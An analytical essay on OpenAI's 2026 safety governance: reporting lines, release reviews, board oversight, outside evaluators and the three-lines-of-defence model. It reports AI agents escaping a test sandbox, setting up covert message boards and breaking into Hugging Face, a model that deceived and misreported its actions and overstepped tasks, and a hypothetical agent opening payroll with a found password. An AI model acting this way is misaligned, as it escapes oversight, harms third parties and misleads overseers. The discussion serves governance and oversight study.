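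OpenAI's present reporting line dates from July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, citing Wired, Saachi Jain would replace him for the time being, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams.

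Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Blackett also wanted his scientists close to decisions, but he put them beside the people who used the equipment, while OpenAI has put its safety staff under an executive who is also responsible for the people who build the models. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to what the Ministry of Aircraft Production wanted in 1943, though the comparison is loose because OpenAI's researchers are also the first people to use the models.

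It is not clear whom Glaese reports to. Chen is a reasonable guess, since he explained the change, but the reports do not confirm it.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team.

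That matters if nobody is responsible for the overall danger from a model. Constantin's original article said that no single team now had a complete view of it. According to OpenAI, Jain can assemble that view, but has to do so alongside the rest of the company's safety work. The head of preparedness might have been the obvious person for the job. OpenAI still had one in July, according to Engadget, but the company's reply in August mentioned only Jain and the three research areas.

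### Who advises on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework. According to the April 2025 update, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and judges the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It then advises whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation.

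Like an operational research section, the Safety Advisory Group advises but has no veto. Unlike a section, which did its own analysis, the group reviews other people's, so a tester's finding may pass through several people before it reaches the decision-maker.

The group's membership also matters, because members who run research or products might be judging their own work. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025, the framework did not name the members. A spokesperson said the group had been working for two months under someone named Agarwal.

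OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, describes the standard for release. It covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI will not release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. When the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and what could make that reasoning fail. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform this record "as available and appropriate".

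The framework also lets OpenAI treat a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. This is sensible, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it decided that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities and tightened its controls without waiting for proof.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" allows some decisions to go ahead without the group. That could be reasonable for minor decisions, but the group would be weaker if managers could also choose which major ones it reviewed.

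### What reaches the board

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that develops and sells the models. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety and security practices at both organisations.

When the committee began in May 2024, its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as its chief scientist and head of security. That September OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer a member. This removed a conflict of interest, since Altman had been helping to oversee decisions by the leaders of the company he runs.

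The committee still existed in late 2026, with Kolter as chair. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI.

Christiano may be an uncomfortable choice for the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that people would irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify, a standard that would also apply to the committee's work.

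The directors of OpenAI's business must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), this rule is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let the company restructure. The rule will be hard to enforce, because a director who wants to release a model can usually argue that doing so serves the mission.

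The committee oversees the leaders' decisions under the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI presents it with material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. In July 2026 OpenAI promised to go over its review of a serious security incident with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

All of this could reach the committee through management, whereas an internal auditor can report directly to the board. The Frontier Governance Framework lists employee reports as one way to detect an incident but gives employees no route to the board. OpenAI may have such a route elsewhere. Without one, the committee would depend on Jain's superiors to tell it when they had overruled Jain.

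### The warning in May

The incident that OpenAI promised to review was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, so a review before public release would not have caught the problem.

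According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed weeks earlier, in late May, that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet without permission. The agents had set up the board inside a shared service for installing software.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out that service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known security hole and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July, about six weeks after the first warning, they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

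In some ways this resembles *Columbia*'s last flight, when engineers' worries went unheard. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone suppressed the warning to protect a product or a deadline. One team had information that another needed, and having both report to someone more senior would not by itself have passed it on. The failure also can't count against the new reporting line, because OpenAI missed the early signs before the July reorganisation.

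California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, broke its internal policies and put growth before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, so it noticed the attack before OpenAI did in either version.

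After the incident, OpenAI made clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The new monitoring system uses simple detectors to look for suspicious activity, then passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

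This gives safety staff a power that no operational research section had, although they share it with researchers who may want the run to continue. The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what *Columbia*'s engineers faced. But an agent could keep working for an hour even if everyone meets OpenAI's targets, which include sending an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem.

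The rule also works only where OpenAI runs the monitors, and before July it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. In its own review, OpenAI later estimated that its newer system would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had improved that system with hindsight.

OpenAI has also started to ask for a written case before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation for every frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for success. The goal is a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case also needs a reader who is willing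 to reject it, so it still matters whom that reader reports to.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision.

OpenAI's own tests had found that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks. It had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up on hard tasks.

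These improvements and faults may be connected, because a model that keeps trying when a task gets hard has more chances to overstep. OpenAI had seen an extreme case in July, when agents stuck on very hard problems began attacking other companies' systems. Jain said safety and alignment involve a trade-off.

The public accounts say only that OpenAI's researchers tested the model. They do not say whether those researchers worked for Jain or who advised against the release. Jain explained the decision to the press and, as head of safety systems, very probably had a say in it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders would decide. But neither Rai nor NDTV Profit says whether the group met, whether the leaders first wanted to go ahead, or whether the board's committee took part.

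OpenAI's decision is evidence that bad test results can stop a release at a company whose safety teams report to research. OpenAI gave something up by making it, since the company was about to hold its developer conference and had a launch planned. The decision is weaker evidence that the safety teams could win an argument with the people above them, because those people may not have disagreed.

The model's faults also made it a worse product. A customer who asks an agent to tidy up some files does not want it to change other files and then give a false account of what it did, so a product head with no particular interest in safety might also have delayed the launch. A harder test of the reporting line would be a model that worked very well for customers but could also help a few of them build a weapon.

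Outside pressure probably mattered too. The attack on Hugging Face was recent, OpenAI was still reviewing what other models had done in tests, and Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. Another embarrassing incident might have harmed the company more than a late release would have.

The press described the release as shelved, scrapped or cancelled. In November OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. That wording suggests a delay, so OpenAI may still release the model or a revised version.

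### Legal duties and the White House accord

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the legal entity responsible for complying in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible in the European Union.

For European purposes, the board of the Irish company also oversees the most serious risks, so two boards have some responsibility for the same models. The framework does not explain what would happen if the Irish directors had doubts about a model that the Foundation's committee was satisfied with.

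OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework, which can be proposed by the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and several other officers. The company reviews the framework at least once a year. It presents material changes to both the Foundation's committee and the Irish board, and publishes its reasons for them within 30 days.

These procedures make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its rules quietly, but they do little to determine whom a safety researcher reports to. OpenAI says the framework met the legal requirements in both places before the July reorganisation, but nothing in it prevented the company from then moving the safety teams under a research executive.

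On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

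A company can have a board committee on safety with almost any reporting line below it. OpenAI had such a committee for more than two years before signing the accord, and repeatedly reorganised its safety staff during that time. The accord could change more at companies without one. An outside auditor could help more, if the auditor can ask staff what happened to their warnings as well as read the company's procedures.

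### Evaluators from outside

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Goodfire's analysis is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

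Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An ordinary test before release could not check the third claim, because the evidence is in the company's own records. Blackett wanted scientists in the operations room for the same reason.

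The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, agrees. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an NPR report.

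If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. This could deter the people evaluators most need to hear from, such as someone whose manager has dismissed a concern. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

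The rules on publication are better. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

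Larnder's rules let a commander withhold a report without outsiders knowing it existed. OpenAI can still keep some of Apollo's evidence from the public, but readers should at least learn that some was withheld. Apollo's team also works for Apollo, so no OpenAI executive decides its members' promotions after a critical report.

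## Should an AI safety team report to a product head, the chief executive or the board?

Apollo's evaluators will leave OpenAI after four months, but a company's own safety team stays, and someone inside the company sets its budget and decides its promotions. The RAF wanted its scientists to work for the people who used the equipment rather than the people who made it. An AI company can't simply copy that rule, because it both makes and runs its models.

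### Who corresponds to the commander-in-chief

Sir Arthur Harris directed Bomber Command's operations, but the Ministry of Aircraft Production was responsible for getting its bombers built. An AI company's product head has both responsibilities. He holds the usage logs, customer complaints and incident reports, which are the company's closest equivalent to a command's operations room, but he also has to get the product built and sold on time. A research executive, like the one in charge of OpenAI's safety teams, has a similar conflict earlier in a model's life.

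The chief executive is a closer match, because she can change how the company trains a model, delay a release, settle arguments between departments and move staff between them. But Coastal Command and the radar laboratory worked for different ministers when they disagreed about how high aircraft should fly, whereas both sides of such an argument in an AI company work for the chief executive.

The board is more like the Air Ministry or the War Cabinet. It can overrule or replace the chief executive, but it doesn't run the company from day to day.

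The safety team belongs under the product head or the chief executive if the wartime rule mattered because it had analysts work for the user. If it mattered because it kept them from working for anyone whose product they had to judge, the team needs a way to reach the board without going through either executive, at least when the chief executive has a stake in the answer.

### Five tests of a reporting line

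With a good reporting line, the team can get data, and someone with the power to act decides quickly on its findings. That person should have little motive to soften the findings, and nobody with such a motive should control the team's budget or its members' careers. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each line would work in a typical company.

| Test | Product head | Chief executive | Board |
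|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Best: the logs and engineers are in his department | Good, if she orders departments to share | Poor, unless it has its own staff |
| Speed | Hours | Days | Days if the chair calls a meeting, otherwise weeks |
| Power to act | Can change the product, but usually not training or internal use | Can change training, release and internal use | Can overrule or replace the chief executive, but can't fix a model |
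| Motive to soften findings | Strong: the company judges him on launches | Considerable: she answers for revenue and strategy | Weaker, though directors may not want to cross the chief executive |
| Control of budget and careers | Lies with the person whose product the team tests | Lies above the product head, with someone who also wants the launch | Independent, if the board really makes these decisions itself |

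For everyday faults, the product head is probably the best person to report to. Safety staff in his department can read the logs, talk to the engineers and change a design before anyone has invested much in it. Many dangerous faults also annoy customers, so he will often want to fix them. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the people closest to a risk should be responsible for managing it. He would give final responsibility to the executive in charge of product or research, and generally advises against sharing it between executives because that can dilute it. A separate safety department could also dilute responsibility if engineers came to see safety as its job and not theirs.

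An engineer who manages a risk is a poor judge of how well he has managed it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who develop a model often also test it. They have strong incentives to finish and release it quickly, so they may play down a worrying result, perhaps without meaning to. A product head who controls the testers' promotions adds to the pressure, especially when the danger falls on people who aren't customers. A product head's authority is also too narrow. He would have had little reason to oversee the unreleased research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

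The chief executive can stop a training run, keep an unreleased model away from employees, or make the product department wait for a fix from research. A head of safety with direct access can reach her the same day. Giving him the same rank as the heads of research and product would also help, since the heads of the RAF's sections ranked below the officers whose methods they criticised.

The drawback of reporting to the chief executive is that a serious finding may be about her own plans. She raises the money, promises the launch dates and decides how fast the company tries to move. A head of safety whom she appoints, pays and can dismiss depends on her even more than Dickins, Bomber Command's chief scientist, depended on Harris, because Dickins had a separate employer. If she wants to hear bad news, reporting to her is probably the best of the three options for most purposes. But the safety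 staff can't choose who runs the company, and outsiders can't easily tell how she treats the staff.

Only the board can protect the team from the chief executive. It can set the team's budget and decide who leads the team, and its outside directors have no product to ship. However, as Schuett explains, these directors work part-time and rely on the executives for information, and the executives may tell them only what they want to hear.

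The board's power over the chief executive can also be smaller than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but he was back within days, and directors who had removed him resigned after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. According to Schuett, those directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information, though many details of the case were not public.

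A team that worked only for the board might lose its data too. Engineers who expect every remark to reach the directors will be careful what they say, and the team could be left out of the meetings where the company designs its models.

### One finding, two weeks before release

Suppose a company is 14 days from releasing an agent for office work. In one test, the agent has permission only to read a folder and write a report. In 12 of 400 runs, it finds a password in the folder and uses it to open the payroll system.

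That is 3 per cent of runs and, allowing for chance, the true rate in this test could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent. Nobody knows the rate in ordinary use, where the agent may seldom come across exposed passwords. If that rate is a hundred times lower than 3 per cent and customers give the agent 100,000 such tasks a day, it will still overstep about 30 times a day.

If the team reports to the product head, he hears about the result that afternoon. His engineers read the 12 runs the next day and add a filter that hides passwords from the agent. By day 5 they have repeated the test, and the agent oversteps in only 2 of 400 runs. Reporting to the chief executive or the board would not have produced this improvement any sooner. But the filter mostly works by keeping passwords out of the agent's reach, and the agent may still use any other access it comes across. The product head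 has to decide whether that matters nine days before a launch that his bonus depends on. He can call the remaining two runs unrealistic even if the tester disagrees, because the tester works for him.

If the team reports to the chief executive, the head of safety sees her on day 2, and she hears the product head's answer on day 3. She has more choices than the product head did. She can delay the release, launch the agent without letting it log in to other systems, limit it to a few customers or order more training. She can also stop her own employees from using it, which matters if they have been doing so for weeks. Suppose more training would take three weeks and she has promised the agent to a large customer on day 14. A restricted launch may be a sensible compromise. But if she launches in full, the head of safety has no one else to take the concern to.

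If the team reports to a board committee that meets every three months, the chance of a regular meeting within the next 14 days is about 15 per cent (14/91), and the average wait is six and a half weeks. The chair could call a special meeting for day 7. The directors would then have to judge whether 3 per cent is a lot from a short paper by the safety team and a longer reply from management, with no staff of their own to examine the runs. They could order the company to hold the release. They would be unlikely to think of the password filter, and if the finding had gone only to them, the engineers would have lost a week.

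The company can avoid most of this by sending the finding to different people for different purposes. The engineers get it the same day so they can start on a fix. The chief executive uses it to decide about the release. If the head of safety disagrees with her decision, he sends the same paper to the chair of the board committee, and the launch waits until the chair replies. This would cause little delay if he did it rarely.

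Regulation does not settle who makes the judgement. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice, commits signatories to fully assess a model's most serious risks before putting the model on the market. If the risks aren't acceptable, they have to add safeguards and assess the model again. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Someone still has to decide whether 2 runs in 400 meets those criteria, and the reporting line largely determines who.

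### How often a finding arrives

Everyone who handles a report can shorten it, soften it or forget it, as happened to the *Columbia* engineers' briefing. Suppose that each manager passes a finding on intact with probability 0.8, whatever the other managers do. With two managers between the tester and the decision-maker, the finding arrives intact with probability

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

More than a third of findings therefore get lost or damaged. With three managers, about half do.

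Now give the tester a second route that doesn't depend on either manager, such as an auditor who works for the board, and suppose that it also succeeds with probability 0.8. The finding fails to arrive only if both routes fail, so it arrives with probability

1 − (1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.8) = 1 − 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.93.

This is a bigger improvement than removing one of the managers, which would raise the chance only to 0.8.

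The improvement depends on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that the second route is an online form for safety concerns, which goes to the more senior of the two managers. If he would stop a finding that came from the manager below him, he would also stop it when it came through the form. The finding arrives only if he lets it through, which has a probability of 0.8, so the chance of losing it is 20 per cent instead of 7, and adding more forms that go to him would not reduce it.

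Two reporting routes can fail together without anyone conspiring. The same executive may decide the bonuses of people on both, or everyone involved may own shares that would gain value from a successful launch. Both routes may also rely on the same faulty test. A safety team, an advisory group and a board committee provide much less protection if all three learn about a model from one report that the research department wrote.

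The figure of 0.8 is invented, and real managers are probably more willing to pass on good news than bad. The calculation also ignores the useful work managers do in stopping false alarms. If a team raises 50 concerns a year and only two are serious, directors who receive all 50 may overlook those two. Schuett mentions the "assurance fatigue" that boards can suffer when several checkers report to them without coordination. The second route will work better if the team uses it only for the most serious findings and for cases where an executive has overruled the team.

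### Where the wartime comparison fails

Wartime commanders and their analysts mostly shared an aim. Joubert and his scientists wanted to sink U-boats, so none of them gained when depth charges exploded too deep. But a company that sells a model can profit, at least for a while, from a release that makes the public less safe. The closest wartime parallel is Bomber Command's choice of targets, where the commander was committed to one answer.

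Another difference is that the sections advised on how to achieve more with the available aircraft and weapons, and did not certify that an operation was safe enough to go ahead. An AI safety team is also an adviser when it helps engineers build an agent that stays within its permissions. At other times it has to judge whether the company should release the agent at all, and its colleagues may then treat it as an opponent. The RAF's experience is good evidence for keeping analysts close to decisions when their job is to improve operations, but much weaker evidence about who should certify that something is safe.

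Finally, the commands got frequent feedback. Coastal Command had 215 attacks to study when it examined the setting of its depth charges, and Bomber Command counted its losses after every raid. An AI company's chief executive can ignore a sound warning and usually see nothing go wrong. Suppose each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster at a careful company and a 1 in 100 chance at a careless one. After 50 releases, the careful company would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one a 61 per cent chance, so a clean record would be only slight evidence that a company was careful.

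Smaller failures are more common and so easier to learn from. A company can count how often its agents exceed their permissions in tests and in its employees' daily use, and see whether a new safeguard reduces the number. The safety team can then work more like a wartime section, as long as small failures have the same causes as large ones. That is plausible for agents that break into computer systems, but less so for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because that failure may have few harmless versions to count.

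### Separate people to help and to check

Since improving a model and certifying it are different jobs, a company can give them to different people. Schuett proposes that AI companies do this with the "three lines of defence", a scheme common in banking and other industries. It divides the work as follows:

- Product and research staff manage the risks of what they build.
- Risk and compliance specialists help them and challenge their decisions.
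- Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

For the office agent, the engineers would write the password filter, and the risk specialists would debate whether 2 runs in 400 is few enough. The auditors would check whether the test was sound and whether anyone had changed the result as it was reported upward.

In Schuett's version, a chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. This officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that estimate is.

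An existing safety team's place is less clear. In 2022 Schuett thought that companies should arguably not ask technical safety teams to do the risk specialists' job, because these teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for managing risk. That objection is weaker now that companies have set up teams specifically to assess dangerous capabilities. But a researcher who has spent a year developing a safeguard is still a poor choice to certify it.

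The scheme is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett knew of no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The research he cites is mostly on internal audit alone. It includes a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The managers may have been right, but the survey didn't measure the risk itself. Some banks already used the scheme before the financial crisis, and it did not protect them, though they may have used it badly.

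Schuett also reports criticisms that risk specialists in banks have often been too close to the people making the profits, have lacked the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. The shortage of expertise could be worse in AI, where many of the people who understand a new model best built it. Another criticism is that three layers of checking give everyone a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett takes these shortcomings seriously but doesn't think they discredit the whole scheme, which he says has improved over the years. He attributes the complaint that internal auditors tend to side with management mainly to how a company sets up its audit and whom it hires. He may be right, but almost any failure could be blamed on poor setup and hiring.

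*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between audits of a company's models, of the technical systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring, and of its governance, including who can override a safety decision. Audits of models are the most direct check on dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly audit would leave room for about three releases between one audit and the next.

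An auditor is also most likely to find out what happened to a lost warning by auditing governance. The auditor could trace each of 20 findings from the past year, starting with the tester's notes and ending with the final decision. OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators don't seem to include this kind of audit. ITPro reports that OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. However, the evaluators' tasks concern the models, the monitoring and the tests.

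The accord resembles the three lines of defence. Besides the external auditor and the board committee, it calls for an internal team to check that a company's controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the White House announced after meeting the companies on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

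A committee with several sources of information is less likely to miss a serious finding if the sources are independent. The accord leaves much of that to the companies. It names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Avani Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. If the chief executive chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different firm next year, the auditor has much the same problem as the safety team.

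Company charts can also make oversight look more independent than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the Abu Dhabi company G42 half marks for having people who can challenge management, because it has a Frontier AI Governance Board. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They may well argue with their colleagues, but they are company officers, not a board of directors. G42 also gets half marks for its risk reporting. It promises to report to this board and its executive leadership committee on tests of its most advanced models at least every six months, which is too slow for a finding made two weeks before a launch.

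A safety team's budget deserves as much attention as its reporting line. NASA's safety office reported to the head of the agency for years without the budget to do its own analysis. The European code requires companies to describe how they allocate responsibility for serious risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, also covers the allocation of resources.

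A large AI company could reasonably keep most safety staff beside the research and product teams. They would work for a head of safety who reported to the chief executive but could go to the board committee without the chief executive's permission. A much smaller audit team would work for the committee, which would appoint the team's head and set its budget and pay. The auditors could read logs and test records without asking the department they were checking.

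This would have drawbacks. Schuett thinks internal auditors might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing it. A company that accepts such delays may lose customers to rivals that don't, which is one reason not to rely on companies to do this voluntarily. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests training some AI specialists in auditing and some auditors in AI. The auditors would also need enough technical skill to reanalyse a test themselves. Without it, they might stay silent in meetings, as NASA's safety staff did.

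A small company might not be able to afford a separate audit team. Schuett suggests that research laboratories without one give the task to at least one person. Gomez and colleagues favour combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists for AI developers generally. Outsiders are likely to be more independent, but each one who sees the company's secrets adds to the risk of a leak.

Auditors could also help an employee whose manager tries to suppress a safety concern. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who could report the matter to the board without making sensitive details public.

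This fails if management has informal influence over the auditors, which Schuett calls a constant problem for internal audit. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter also recommended a channel for staff to write anonymously to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for the most advanced models. Officials there would probably struggle to judge the office agent's test results before day 14, but the engineer could still reach them after the research lead, the auditors and the directors had all dropped the matter.
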